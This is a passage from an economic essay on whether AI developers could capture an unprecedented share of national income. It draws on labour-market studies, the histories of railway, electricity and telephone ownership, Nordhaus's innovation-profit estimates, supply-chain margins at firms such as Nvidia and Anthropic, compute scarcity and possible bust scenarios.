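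Departures did not increase, so the gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. It is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it as an aid. That pattern fits replacement by AI better than it fits explanations such as higher interest rates.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect, and some of their results weaken the case. In a related comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves that gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These adjustments might remove part of AI's real effect, because AI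 may be best at the knowledge that colleges teach. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

Occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study that reported a 16% decline, also found earlier differences and concluded that the attribution to AI was flawed.

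Canadian data suggest a smaller role for AI. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. The American study also found no widespread job losses. The findings from the two countries differ more on young people. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that a later Statistics Canada study found that young people were having a harder time getting jobs, but found little sign that AI was the cause.

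The Bank of Canada, however, found a pattern similar to the American one. Unemployed workers have had more trouble finding jobs in occupations exposed to AI, while people in those occupations leave or lose their jobs at about the same rate as others. The estimated gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers was 13.9 percentage points in 2025, up from 2.2 points in 2015–2019, according to The Logic. The bank's researchers warn that AI may not be the only cause.

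In a Wall Street Journal survey described in Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, economists split almost evenly on whether AI was already reducing employment. Based on the Stanford study, AI has more likely than not had some effect on young workers' hiring, since there is no better explanation for the link between hiring and automated tasks, but the size of the effect is unknown.

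Labour's record-low share of income is even harder to attribute to AI. The share can fall because wages fall or because profits grow faster than wages, and it had been drifting down since about 2000, long before ChatGPT. Revenue is a more direct test of the first premise, and Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue is still less than 0.4% of American GDP.

### Capital's share and the developers' share

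Even if we had clear proof that AI was replacing workers, we would know little about who received the money. If the workers who lost the $3.2 trillion in wages found no other jobs, and their employers left their own prices unchanged, labour's share of income would fall by ten percentage points. AI suppliers would receive one of those points, and the owners of the banks, shops and hospitals that buy the AI would receive the other nine.

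Trammell and Patel's forecast is also about capital as a whole, which includes robots, factories, chips and power stations as well as models. They expect most of the profit from a new technology to go to the owners of its complementary assets, the scarce things it needs to be useful, although its developers tend to do better than the average firm. If competition kept the price of machine work close to the cost of running the models, labour's share of income could approach zero while the developers earned very little profit.

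## What the owners of railways, electricity and telephone networks kept

Railways, electricity and telephones each changed how almost every business worked, and a few companies came to own each of them, but the owners kept only part of the value. For American railways in 1890, one estimate puts the annual return to investors at 3.5% of what the network had cost, and the return to society as a whole at 48%. This history is the best evidence against the second premise, that AI's suppliers keep much of the income it earns. But the 48% depends on contested assumptions, and law and competition did much to limit what the owners kept. AI suppliers might not face those limits.

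### How the railways consolidated

In 1850 most American railways were short lines with separate owners, even where the lines joined end to end. By 1875, according to Moody's *The Railroad Builders* (1919), five companies ran continuous routes from the Atlantic coast to the Midwest. Later mergers often followed bankruptcy. A railway with half-empty trains gains from any freight that pays more than the extra cost of carrying it, so two railways serving the same cities could undercut each other until neither could pay the interest on its debts. By 1895 a third of the country's railway mileage belonged to bankrupt companies, according to Encyclopedia.com's *The Railroads*. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised the failed companies and combined them.

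Emory Johnson's 1903 textbook *American Railway Transportation* lists eight groups of owners that controlled two-thirds of American railway mileage in 1902. The University of Groningen's *Consolidations* lists seven groups that controlled about two-thirds of the mileage and 85% of the earnings in 1906. The counts differ mainly because Johnson lists the Atlantic Coast Line separately from Morgan's other railways. Johnson also observed that the groups were beginning to cooperate and that competition over rates was fading.

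### Where the 3.5% and the 48% come from

Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT, quotes both figures in an essay arguing that AI developers will not capture most of AI's value. They originate in a footnote by Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*. The railways' profits in 1890, plus the interest they paid to lenders and a few adjustments, came to $285 million. The network and its land had cost $8.12 billion, so the private return was 3.5%. For the social return, Hornbeck and Rotemberg added $414 million a year for the higher value of farmland and $3,204 million for higher productivity in the rest of the economy:

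($285 million + $414 million + $3,204 million) ÷ $8,121 million = 48%

Investors received $285 million of this $3.9 billion, or 7%. Most of the total comes from the estimate for productivity, and economists have disagreed about the railways' wider benefits since the 1960s.

In 1964, the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that doing without railways in 1890 would have cost 2.7% of national income. People would have used rivers, canals and wagons instead, and some land far from water would have gone out of use. He regarded 2.7% as an upper limit, since people could have reduced the loss by shipping less.

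Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, instead measured each county's access to markets. In simplified form, they added up the population of all other counties, giving less weight to those that were expensive to reach:

market access of county *c* = sum over other counties *d* of (population of *d* ÷ (cost of shipping from *c* to *d*)^θ)

θ determines how quickly trade falls as shipping costs rise. By this measure, a new line can benefit a farm hundreds of miles away. Workers and capital can move but land cannot, so in the model the benefits end up in land prices. Without railways, farmland would have been worth about 60% less, equivalent to an annual loss of 3.2% of national income.

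Both studies assume that businesses were already producing the efficient amount. Hornbeck and Rotemberg drop this assumption because manufacturers in the average county spent only about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue. Suppose a furniture maker spends $80 a year to make $100 worth of chairs but limits production to keep its price up. If a railway brings it enough new customers to double its output, the economy gains $20 a year beyond the cost of the extra inputs, but the railway receives only the freight charge.

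On this basis, they estimate that productivity would have been 26.7% lower in 1890 without railways. The estimated loss falls to 16.5% if only manufacturing had such gaps between cost and revenue, and to zero if no sector did.

The estimate also depends on migration. The 26.7% figure assumes that, without railways, people leave or never arrive until those who remain are as well off as they were with railways, which requires a population 66% smaller. If the population stays the same, the productivity loss is only 5.5%, or about $660 million. Using that figure in the calculation above lowers the social return to 17% and raises the investors' share of the gain to 21%. But the calculation then leaves out a large benefit to workers, who would have been about a third worse off without railways, so the investors' true share in this case is probably well below 21%.

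If everyone else gained only 2.7% of national income, about $325 million, as Fogel's estimate implies, investors kept almost half of the total. The 7% figure is therefore much less certain than Catalini's use of it suggests. The investors' share is still more likely to have been low than high, because the gaps between cost and revenue appear in the census data and the workers' benefit is large even without migration.

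The 3.5% return was low even for the time, when mortgages paid about 8% on average, so the typical railway investor earned no rent. But the 3.5% figure depends on the cost the companies reported, and they had often inflated their accounts. Johnson explains that many had sold shares below face value or given them away to bond buyers. If the reported cost was too high, the true return was above 3.5%, although the 7% share would not change.

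Some of the people who controlled railways also did far better than their investors. The historian Richard White says in *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself* (Thompson, 2025) that the promoters of the transcontinental lines grew rich from subsidies and loans while stockholders and bondholders bore the costs.

The most serious problem is that the figure is for 1890, when railways still competed fiercely, before their final consolidation and before effective regulation. It is evidence of what owners kept in an overbuilt industry, not of what a monopoly could have kept. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that two-thirds of the productivity gain would have remained even if every freight rate had doubled, so a united industry could have taken much more from its customers. Johnson reports that the proportion of railway stock that paid a dividend rose from 28% in 1897 to 51%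 in 1901, as the groups combined, but the economy was also recovering from a depression.

A small share of a very large gain can still be a large income. The $285 million was about 2.4% of GDP, so a single company that owned every American railway in 1890 would have passed the 2% threshold for unprecedented income. If seven groups had split 85% of that income equally, each would have received about 0.3% of GDP, roughly the share that General Motors earned in 1955.

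### Standard Oil against the Pennsylvania Railroad

In 1876 the Pennsylvania Railroad was the largest freight carrier in the world, and most of the oil it carried belonged to Standard Oil. The railroad's affiliate, the Empire Transportation Company, also transported oil. When Empire expanded into refining, which was Standard's business, Rockefeller demanded that it withdraw, but Tom Scott, the railroad's president, refused.

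Standard moved its oil to rival railways, and the Pennsylvania cut its rates to attract other refiners. Catalini quotes one of Scott's lieutenants, who recalled that the railway sometimes paid back more in rebates than it had charged for the freight. Then the national rail strike of 1877 emptied the Pennsylvania's treasury, and Standard bought Empire's assets. Within months the Pennsylvania was paying Standard 20 cents a barrel, even on crude oil it carried for Standard's competitors.

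Standard could do this because it had other ways to ship its oil. The Observatory's *Chapter 6*, a reprint of the journalist Ida Tarbell's history of the company, names the Erie and the New York Central railroads as Standard's allies. Standard also had cash. It had kept the price of refined oil high for nearly six months the previous winter, according to the same history on PageTutor.

Granitz and Klein (1996) argue in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* that the railways were more Standard Oil's partners than its victims. In their account, the railways had agreed to divide the oil traffic, and Standard enforced the agreement by moving its shipments between them. In return, the railways helped Standard dominate refining. If they are right, the railways created much of the power that Standard used against the Pennsylvania Railroad.

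On either account, some of the value that the railway's owners failed to keep went to another monopolist rather than the public. Independent oil producers then built a pipeline that, according to The Observatory's *Chapter 9*, ended the railways' role in long-distance oil transport. Standard soon controlled the pipelines as well.

### Electricity

Electricity supply was closer to a natural monopoly than railways were, because a second set of wires along a street costs almost as much as the first and reaches no extra customers. In the 1920s Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, gained control of utilities in many states through holding companies, which own shares in other companies.

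Holding companies let a small investment control a large business. Suppose a utility bought $100 million of assets, half with borrowed money. Its shares are worth $50 million, so a holding company can control it with just over $25 million. If the holding company borrows half of that, its shares are worth $12.5 million, and an investor with about $6.3 million can control both companies. But if the utility's assets lose a quarter of their value, its shares fall to $25 million. The holding company's half is then worth $12.5 million, exactly what it owes, so its shareholders have lost everything even though the utility can still produce power.

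Insull's empire collapsed in 1932, and investors lost more than $2 billion, according to Mihir Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. This is stronger evidence about the danger of debt than about how much value utilities could keep, since most of the local electricity companies survived. Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935 to break up the remaining combinations. The local monopolies continued, and state commissions set their rates by a formula of roughly this kind:

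allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × capital invested)

A utility with $1 billion invested and an allowed return of 6% could earn $60 million, however much its customers gained from the electricity.

Factories gained a great deal from electricity. A steam engine drove a whole factory through shafts and belts, so managers had to arrange machines around the shafts. Once each machine had its own electric motor, they could arrange them in the order of the work, which made assembly lines easier to build. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and almost 80% three decades later. Catalini reports that growth in manufacturing output per worker rose from 1.5% a year to 5.1% over roughly the same period. Over ten years, the lower rate raises output per worker by 16% and the higher rate by 64%. Electricity was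 not the only cause of this acceleration. A utility could not charge a factory more for having rearranged its machines well.

Neither Kshirsagar nor Catalini estimates the utilities' share of the gains. It was probably small, partly because of regulation. Utilities also had to offer large factories low rates, because these factories could generate their own electricity and many did.

### Telephones and fibre

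The Bell company, which became AT&T, began with a monopoly protected by its patents. After the main ones expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of competitors entered the market, and by 1907 they had about half of the telephones in the United States. But telephones have a network effect, meaning that each user benefits as more people join. AT&T had the best long-distance network and refused to connect most competitors to it, which made their service less useful. It also bought many of them.

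In 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, AT&T agreed to connect the remaining independent telephone companies to its network. Congress and the states eventually accepted its dominance in exchange for regulation. State commissions set local rates, and from 1934 the Federal Communications Commission regulated long-distance service. AT&T's owners received a safe income, but not a share of what businesses earned by using the telephone. The company paid the same dividend of $9 a share throughout the Depression.

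A legal settlement in 1956 further limited AT&T, which agreed to stay out of most unregulated businesses and to license its existing patents, mostly without charge. These included patents on the transistor, which its researchers had invented in 1947. Other companies built the computer industry on the transistor, while AT&T could not sell computers until the government broke it up in 1984.

During the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay cable and built far more capacity than customers wanted. Prices fell, and several local carriers went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in American history at that point. Level 3 bought the assets of several failed competitors, and Verizon bought WorldCom, which had renamed itself MCI.

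The cable still worked after the bankruptcies. A company that pays $100 million for a cable that cost $1 billion to lay needs only a tenth of the profit the builder needed to earn the same return, so it can sell capacity cheaply. Online shops, streaming services and cloud companies used this network to grow, and Kshirsagar notes that much of the 1990s fibre is still in use. In this case, bankruptcy and excess capacity did more than any regulator to keep long-distance capacity cheap.

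### Limits from technology and limits from law

Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, identifies three limits that kept network owners from capturing more value. They charged for weight and distance, electricity or bandwidth, regardless of how much profit the customer made. They could see little of the customer's business, and they faced barriers to entering it. He acknowledges that regulation imposed much of this, and that it took effect late for railways. The source of each limit matters because a new technology can remove a technical limit, while a legal limit applies to a new industry only if a government extends it.

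| Limit | Railways | Electricity | Telephones and fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates unrelated to the customer's profit | Mostly law, effective from 1903–06 | Law, and factories' ability to generate their own power | Law for AT&T, excess capacity for fibre |
| Little sight of the customer's business | Technology, but only partly | Technology | Mostly technology |
| Barriers to entering the customer's business | Skills, powerful customers and, from 1906, law | Mostly skills | Law for AT&T, mostly skills for fibre |

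Nothing about railway technology required railways to charge every shipper the same rate. Crane's *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* dates Standard's rebates from 1868. By Tarbell's account, a bill to regulate interstate railways failed in 1876 after Standard's allies in Congress obstructed it. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required rates to be "reasonable and just" and created a commission to enforce this, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission could not set rates. According to the Theodore Roosevelt Center, Congress acted against rebates again in the Elkins Act of 1903 and let the commission set maximum rates in the Hepburn Act of 1906. Enforceable limits on prices therefore came thirty years after the first serious bill.

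The second limit was partly technical. A railway had no access to a farmer's accounts, but it had records of what each customer shipped, how much and where. In 1872 several railways agreed to give Rockefeller and a group of other refiners records of their competitors' oil shipments, but public anger stopped the scheme before it took effect.

Kshirsagar's third limit is the least convincing for railways. Running a farm does take different skills from running a railway, but the Pennsylvania Railroad refined oil through Empire until Standard Oil forced it out. According to Johnson's textbook, some railway companies also mined the Pennsylvania coal they transported. The Hepburn Act stopped railways from carrying most of their own goods across state lines.

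### What an average can show about an extreme case

These networks are only a few famous examples. William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimates that, on average, innovators across the American economy outside farming kept about 2.2% of the value of technological progress between 1948 and 2001.

Schumpeterian profits are profits above the normal return on capital that a company earns from innovation. If innovators kept most of the benefit when productivity rose, their profits would rise sharply. If competition passed the benefit on, prices would fall instead. Nordhaus used economy-wide data on productivity, prices and profits to separate the two. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the benefit at first and that this share shrank by about 20% a year as others copied them. The benefit itself lasts, so the innovator's share of its total value is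 lower than 7%:

overall share = initial share × *r* ÷ (*r* + rate at which the share shrinks)

Here *r* is the discount rate, which measures how much less a dollar next year is worth than a dollar today. A rate of 9% gives 7% × 9 ÷ 29, or about 2.2%.

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised*, added estimates for major industries and again found a very small share. The alchemist in the title learns to make gold and expects to sell it at today's price, but the price will fall once gold is plentiful. Nordhaus thought investors in internet companies had made the same mistake in the 1990s.

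His method counts all productivity growth as innovation, including improvements nobody could have sold, such as those from public research. It therefore probably understates the share kept by companies with a product to sell. The method also counts only profits, so it misses any gains innovators paid out as high salaries.

A single innovator could have kept far more than the average share. If every other innovator kept nothing, the owner of an innovation that produced a fraction *s* of all the gains could have kept up to 2.2% ÷ *s* of its value, or 22% if it produced a tenth of the gains. The average sets no limit for an innovation that produced less than 2.2% of the gains. It also sets none for technologies after 2001, and a technology that rivals could not copy would differ from most earlier ones.

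The average is more useful for judging how exceptional AI would have to be. If AI's suppliers kept 2.2% of the value it added to American GDP, a company that sold only in the United States and received all of the suppliers' profit could earn 2% of GDP only if AI accounted for about nine-tenths of GDP. At the railways' 7%, AI would have to account for about 29%.

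## Whether AI developers could keep more of the value they create

AI's suppliers as a group can keep a large share of what customers pay, but so far most of the profit has gone to chipmakers and hardly any to model developers. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia kept 67 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, while Anthropic lost 3 cents on each dollar in roughly the same period. So the second premise, that AI's suppliers keep much of the income it earns, could be true without making any developer powerful.

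That premise is about profit margins, which differ from the share of value a developer captures. In the earlier law firm example, the developer has a 40% margin but captures only 4% of the value. A supplier with a high margin can charge more than its costs, but its customers may still keep most of the benefit.

### Prices, information and competition with customers

Kshirsagar argues that the limits on railways, utilities and telephone companies will not apply to AI developers. Regulators eventually capped what those networks could charge, but nobody caps the price of a token. As an application succeeds, it uses more tokens, so the company running it pays its AI supplier more.

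But a customer's bill depends on how much it uses the model, regardless of how much it profits. Suppose two companies each use a billion tokens at $4 per million, and each pays $4,000. One finds a flaw in a drug trial and saves $1 million, while the other writes product descriptions worth $5,000. The developer receives 0.4% of the first company's gain and 80% of the second's. If it raised everyone's price to collect more from the first company, it would soon lose the second.

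Developers can get around this by charging customers different prices. They charge more for their best models, which customers with more at stake will pay, and negotiate private contracts with large companies. So far these contracts seem to have favoured the buyers, since discounts and price cuts held back Anthropic's growth in the third quarter. Sacra, a research firm, reports that about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 a year provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue. They spent $2.2 million each on average, enough to make bargaining worthwhile. The lack of price regulation helps a developer only if such customers can't switch to another supplier.

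Kshirsagar's point about information is stronger. A railway knew a shipment's weight and destination, but a company that runs a model processes its customers' requests. When Netflix rented Amazon's servers, its own code still did the important work. An AI application does much of its reasoning inside the supplier's model, an arrangement Kshirsagar calls "renting cognition". OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' data by default, but a supplier can see which applications are growing even without reading their requests.

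Developers also compete with their customers. Anthropic sold models to coding tools such as Cursor before it launched its own, Claude Code, in 2025. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at $1 billion within six months and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control of the infrastructure will determine whether entrepreneurs or a few large companies build future applications.

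Catalini sees the same expansion into finance, health, law, design and accounting but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that each move gives customers a reason to switch to open-weight models, which they can run without showing a competitor what they are doing. Cursor's history partly supports him, since the company found an alternative to depending on Anthropic, but only by becoming part of SpaceX, which owns another developer.

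### Complementary assets

Catalini expects developers to keep little of AI's value because models are hard to protect and easy to learn from. A rival can train a cheaper model on a better model's answers, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them.

The economist David Teece explained in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that inventors can usually profit from an invention if patents or secrecy protect it well. If they don't, rivals copy the invention, its price falls, and the profit goes to the owners of the scarce complementary assets needed to make or sell it. An asset that anyone can buy, such as an office computer, earns only a normal return, however necessary it is.

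Teece's best-known case is the CT scanner, which takes X-ray images of slices of the body. The British company EMI invented it and began selling it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals also needed training and repairs, and General Electric already had the staff to provide them. EMI lost its lead within six years and soon left the business.

In the simplest case, whoever supplies the scarcer input gets most of the money. Suppose a model and a hospital's patient records together produce a service worth $100, and running the model costs $10. If three developers offer equally good models and only one hospital has the records, the developers undercut each other until the price of using a model is close to $10, and the hospital keeps about $90. If many hospitals have suitable records and only one model is good enough, its developer can keep most of the $90.

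Chips are currently the scarcest complementary asset. Nvidia had operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter. Operating income at that rate for four quarters would total $310 billion, or about 1% of American GDP. That is half the threshold set earlier for unprecedented income, and no developer is anywhere near it. Nvidia's after-tax profit is running at 0.8% of GDP, compared with about 0.3% for General Motors in 1955, although Nvidia earns much more of its money abroad.

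The table compares margins along the supply chain. Gross margin is the revenue left after the direct costs of the product, and operating margin also subtracts research, sales and other running costs. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated Anthropic's gross margin from data on its compute. The figures for TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, and for Amazon's cloud are a year older than Nvidia's.

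| Company | What it sells | Period | Gross margin | Operating margin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | Third quarter of 2025 | 60% | 51% | Company results |
| Nvidia | Chips | August–October 2026 | 75% | 67% | Nvidia |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | Third quarter of 2025 | | 35% | Company results |
| Anthropic | Models | Second quarter of 2026 | about 44% | 8% | PitchBook; Nolan |
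| Anthropic | Models | Third quarter of 2026 | | −3% | Nolan |
| OpenAI | Models | 2025 | | −160% | Press reports |

Anthropic's loss makes its business look weaker than it is. Excluding stock-based pay and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the previous quarter. Compute and infrastructure cost it $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue. That figure includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests, so the remaining 42% of revenue is not its gross margin.

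Accounting choices also affect the comparison. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirmed this from the company's filing, and Futurum reports that Anthropic records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and running the model costs $50. Anthropic would report a gross margin of 50%. If it counted only the $80 it received as revenue, the margin would be 37.5%, although it would have $30 left in both cases.

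Developers may also be unprofitable because they are investing heavily. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) attributes their losses mostly to this investment. A developer that stopped training new models would look much more profitable for a few months, until customers left for rivals' better models. Current margins are therefore good evidence that developers keep little of the value they create today, but weak evidence of how much a developer could keep if its rivals fell behind.

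Private data could become another scarce asset. Catalini thinks old records matter less than a continuing source of feedback. An insurer that uses AI to settle claims learns months later which ones were fraudulent, and can use that knowledge to improve an open-weight model. Catalini expects such companies' models to match the best general models on the companies' own tasks at lower cost, and expects the companies to send AI developers a falling share of their work.

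A company's data gives it an advantage only as long as general models cannot do the same tasks without it. Bloomberg trained a language model on its large archive of financial documents in 2023, but OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 soon outperformed it on several financial tasks.

Companies with loyal customers have a similar advantage. A bank's clients may not know or care which model answers their questions, so the bank can change suppliers without losing clients. Developers can respond by building their own customer relationships, as Anthropic has with Claude Code. Catalini also expects developers to move into cybersecurity, where customers will pay a lot for a slightly better model, and into biology, where a patent can turn a small lead into a legal monopoly. If a model discovered a successful drug, its developer could own a strongly protected product even if rivals copied the model a month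 later.

### Whether compute stays scarce

Catalini's theory predicts that profit will move away from models, but some of it could move to an industry that is just as concentrated. In his August 2026 post, Amodei argues that AI tends to concentrate power because of the "extreme implications of the scaling laws". Under these laws, a model improves predictably as its developer uses more compute, but each further improvement requires several times as much compute. Few companies can afford the largest training runs.

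Amodei thinks open-weight models help only somewhat, because they shift power towards whoever has the most compute. If two companies can download the same model, but one has 100,000 chips and the other has 1,000, the first can run a hundred times as many copies. That matters a great deal if each copy does an employee's work, though hardly at all if the companies only want questions answered.

He says the owners of compute are roughly the frontier developers, plus perhaps the hardware companies. This probably overstates how much developers own, since they rent most of their machines. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Developers are trying to reduce their dependence on rented machines. Anthropic plans to replace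 its expensive short-term contracts with dedicated infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct.

Catalini replies that hardware shortages tend to end, because everyone can see a shortage of chips or electricity and high prices give investors a reason to build more. He accepts that hardware can stay concentrated and that new capacity takes time, but he thinks hardware is less prone than software to end up with a single winner.

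Google, AMD and Intel already design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. But over the past year Nvidia's revenue doubled while its gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8%, so competition has not yet forced it to cut prices relative to costs. The company expects a margin of 71–72% next quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). The expected drop could be an early effect of competition, but Nvidia has also just begun shipping a new generation of chips, which often cost more to make at first.

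More supply could also come from existing suppliers. Nvidia is working with manufacturers in its supply chain to increase production. If it supplied most of the additional chips, compute would become cheaper but no less concentrated. Catalini is probably right that present shortages will eventually end, but this does not refute Amodei's claim about who will control the compute.

Cheap models can help a hardware company, because customers who pay less for a model can spend more on running it. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and says it is doing so to make AI more open and accessible. It also has a commercial interest in models that anyone can run on its chips.

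Catalini warns that regulation could protect AI developers from competition where the technology does not, either through expensive safety rules or through a cap on the capabilities of open-weight models. Amodei answers that the rules he supports exempt smaller companies. California's SB 53, for example, has a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. That exemption protects start-ups, but it would not help a large company that released open-weight models.

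### A world of thin margins

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a legal scholar, describe a future in which AI companies have enormous revenue but thin profit margins. They suppose that the world economy grows by 10% a year, from $110 trillion today to $672 trillion in 2045. By then, four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy, and each has $10 trillion in annual revenue. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about the same as American grocery shops, so each makes $100 billion a year in profit.

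That would be 0.015% of the world economy. Goldstein and Salib think such companies could reduce wealth inequality because most of the benefit goes to others, but they acknowledge that a monopoly elsewhere in the supply chain could take the gains instead.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the margin. The next table changes only the margin in the scenario and assumes the United States still produces about 30% of world output, which would make its GDP $199 trillion.

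| Profit margin | Annual profit of each company | Share of world GDP | Relative to American GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 billion | 0.015% | 0.05% |
| 8% | $800 billion | 0.12% | 0.4% |
| 30% | $3 trillion | 0.45% | 1.5% |
| 67%, as at Nvidia | $6.7 trillion | 1.0% | 3.4% |

At a 30% profit margin, each company would earn thirty times as much as at 1%, and the four together would earn $12 trillion a year. If investors paid 20 times annual profit, the four would be worth $240 trillion, compared with $8 trillion at a 1% margin. It would then be hard to argue that AI companies reduced inequality, unless their shares were very widely owned.

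Even at a 30% margin, none of the four companies would pass the income threshold of 2% of American GDP. A single company with all $40 trillion in revenue would pass it at a 10% margin. Whether one company's income becomes unprecedented therefore depends on how many companies share the market and what they charge.

A 1% margin is probably too low even for a competitive AI industry. Grocers can operate on that margin because they sell their stock within weeks and need little capital for each dollar of sales. If an AI company needed $1 of chips and buildings for each $1 of annual revenue, and its investors wanted a return of 8%, it would need a margin of 8% to keep those investors. It could avoid needing that capital by renting its compute, but the cloud company would earn the return instead.

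The scenario also leaves little money for training. Goldstein and Salib suppose that prices barely exceed the cost of running the models, but in the same essay they argue that temporary extra profits reward developers for improving them. A competitive industry would more plausibly settle at a margin of several per cent, still far below Nvidia's current margin, with higher profits for whichever company was briefly ahead.

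### Suppliers that own their customers

Cloud companies can profit from AI even if more of the money goes to developers. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $74 billion on paper in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon has since invested another $5 billion and may add up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, and Amazon sells Claude to its own customers through its Bedrock service.

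Some of this money returns to the investor. If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's servers, Amazon reports $5 billion more revenue although no outside customer has paid for anything. *Tackle Corporate Concentration Across the Entire AI Stack*, from the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against such concentration, asserts that companies use "inflated circular spending deals" to consolidate power. The deals make demand look stronger than it is, but lending money to a customer is an old practice and the servers are real. The arrangement becomes dangerous if the developer never earns enough from other customers to keep paying.

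Kshirsagar goes further and describes developers as subordinate partners of the cloud companies. That description fits Anthropic less well now that it buys compute from Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI and sells through three competing clouds. Its non-voting shares also give business partners little formal control. Goldstein and Salib add that Microsoft does not control OpenAI and is often in conflict with it. Amazon and Nvidia have also invested in OpenAI, so Amazon owns part of both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic.

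A stake in a developer gives a cloud company some reason to treat it well, but not a very strong one. Amazon's holding equaled about a fifth of Anthropic's value at the price used to value the holding. If Amazon charged Anthropic an extra dollar for compute, it would gain the dollar and lose roughly 20 cents through its stake. Anthropic's protection is its ability to buy compute from someone else, which the recent shortage has made expensive.

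### What a bust would leave behind

If AI revenue doesn't cover this spending, some companies will fail. Buyers of bankrupt fibre networks could offer cheap capacity because the cable still worked, but Kshirsagar thinks AI chips, whose useful life he estimates at one to three years, become obsolete too quickly for buyers of failed AI companies to do the same. In his view, only companies with large profits from other businesses, namely Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, could keep replacing the chips.

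Cloud companies' accounts imply a longer life for chips. In 2025 Microsoft and Google spread the cost of their servers over six years, while Amazon shortened its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five. These companies benefit from choosing long periods because doing so lowers their reported annual costs. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year over six years, compared with $15,000 over two. But older chips do remain useful while compute is scarce. Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term than long-term capacity in the third quarter, so owners of working machines had little reason to switch them off.

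A bust would test this more severely, since it would remove the shortage. Suppose a new chip costs $40,000, lasts four years and needs $2,000 of electricity and space a year, for a total of $12,000 a year. If it does four times as much work as an old chip, doing the old chip's work on it costs $3,000 a year. The old chip needs $1,000 of electricity and space a year, so a newcomer could pay up to $2,000 a year for it and still compete. If a later generation brought the cost of that work below $1,000 a year, the old chip would not be worth running even if it were free.

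Besides chips, a bankrupt company would leave data centre buildings and power connections, which last for decades. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy these assets cheaply and use them for the next phase of growth. The buyers would still need chips, but would probably pay much less for them than today. Kshirsagar acknowledges that open-weight models could serve the purpose that cheap fibre once did. Unlike chips, these models do not wear out, although newer ones soon surpass them.

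Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The likely buyers have the money. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in one quarter, and the large cloud companies have other profitable businesses. Anthropic might be a buyer or a target. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, but its commitments to suppliers are about six times that.

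Wheeler's argument is more convincing about ownership than about profit. A bust would probably leave fewer independent developers, and the cloud companies would be well placed to buy the ones that failed. But the weak demand that caused the bust would make it hard for the survivors to raise prices, and customers could keep running any open-weight models they had already downloaded.

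## Whether one developer would win the market

Three or four leading developers are a more likely outcome than one. Training costs are rising so quickly that few companies can afford them, but rivals have repeatedly caught up with the leader, and most customers can still change suppliers. The third premise, that one supplier dominates, could still hold if costs rose until only one company could pay them, or if one company made leaving so difficult that its customers would stay even if rivals were better and cheaper.

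### Natural monopoly

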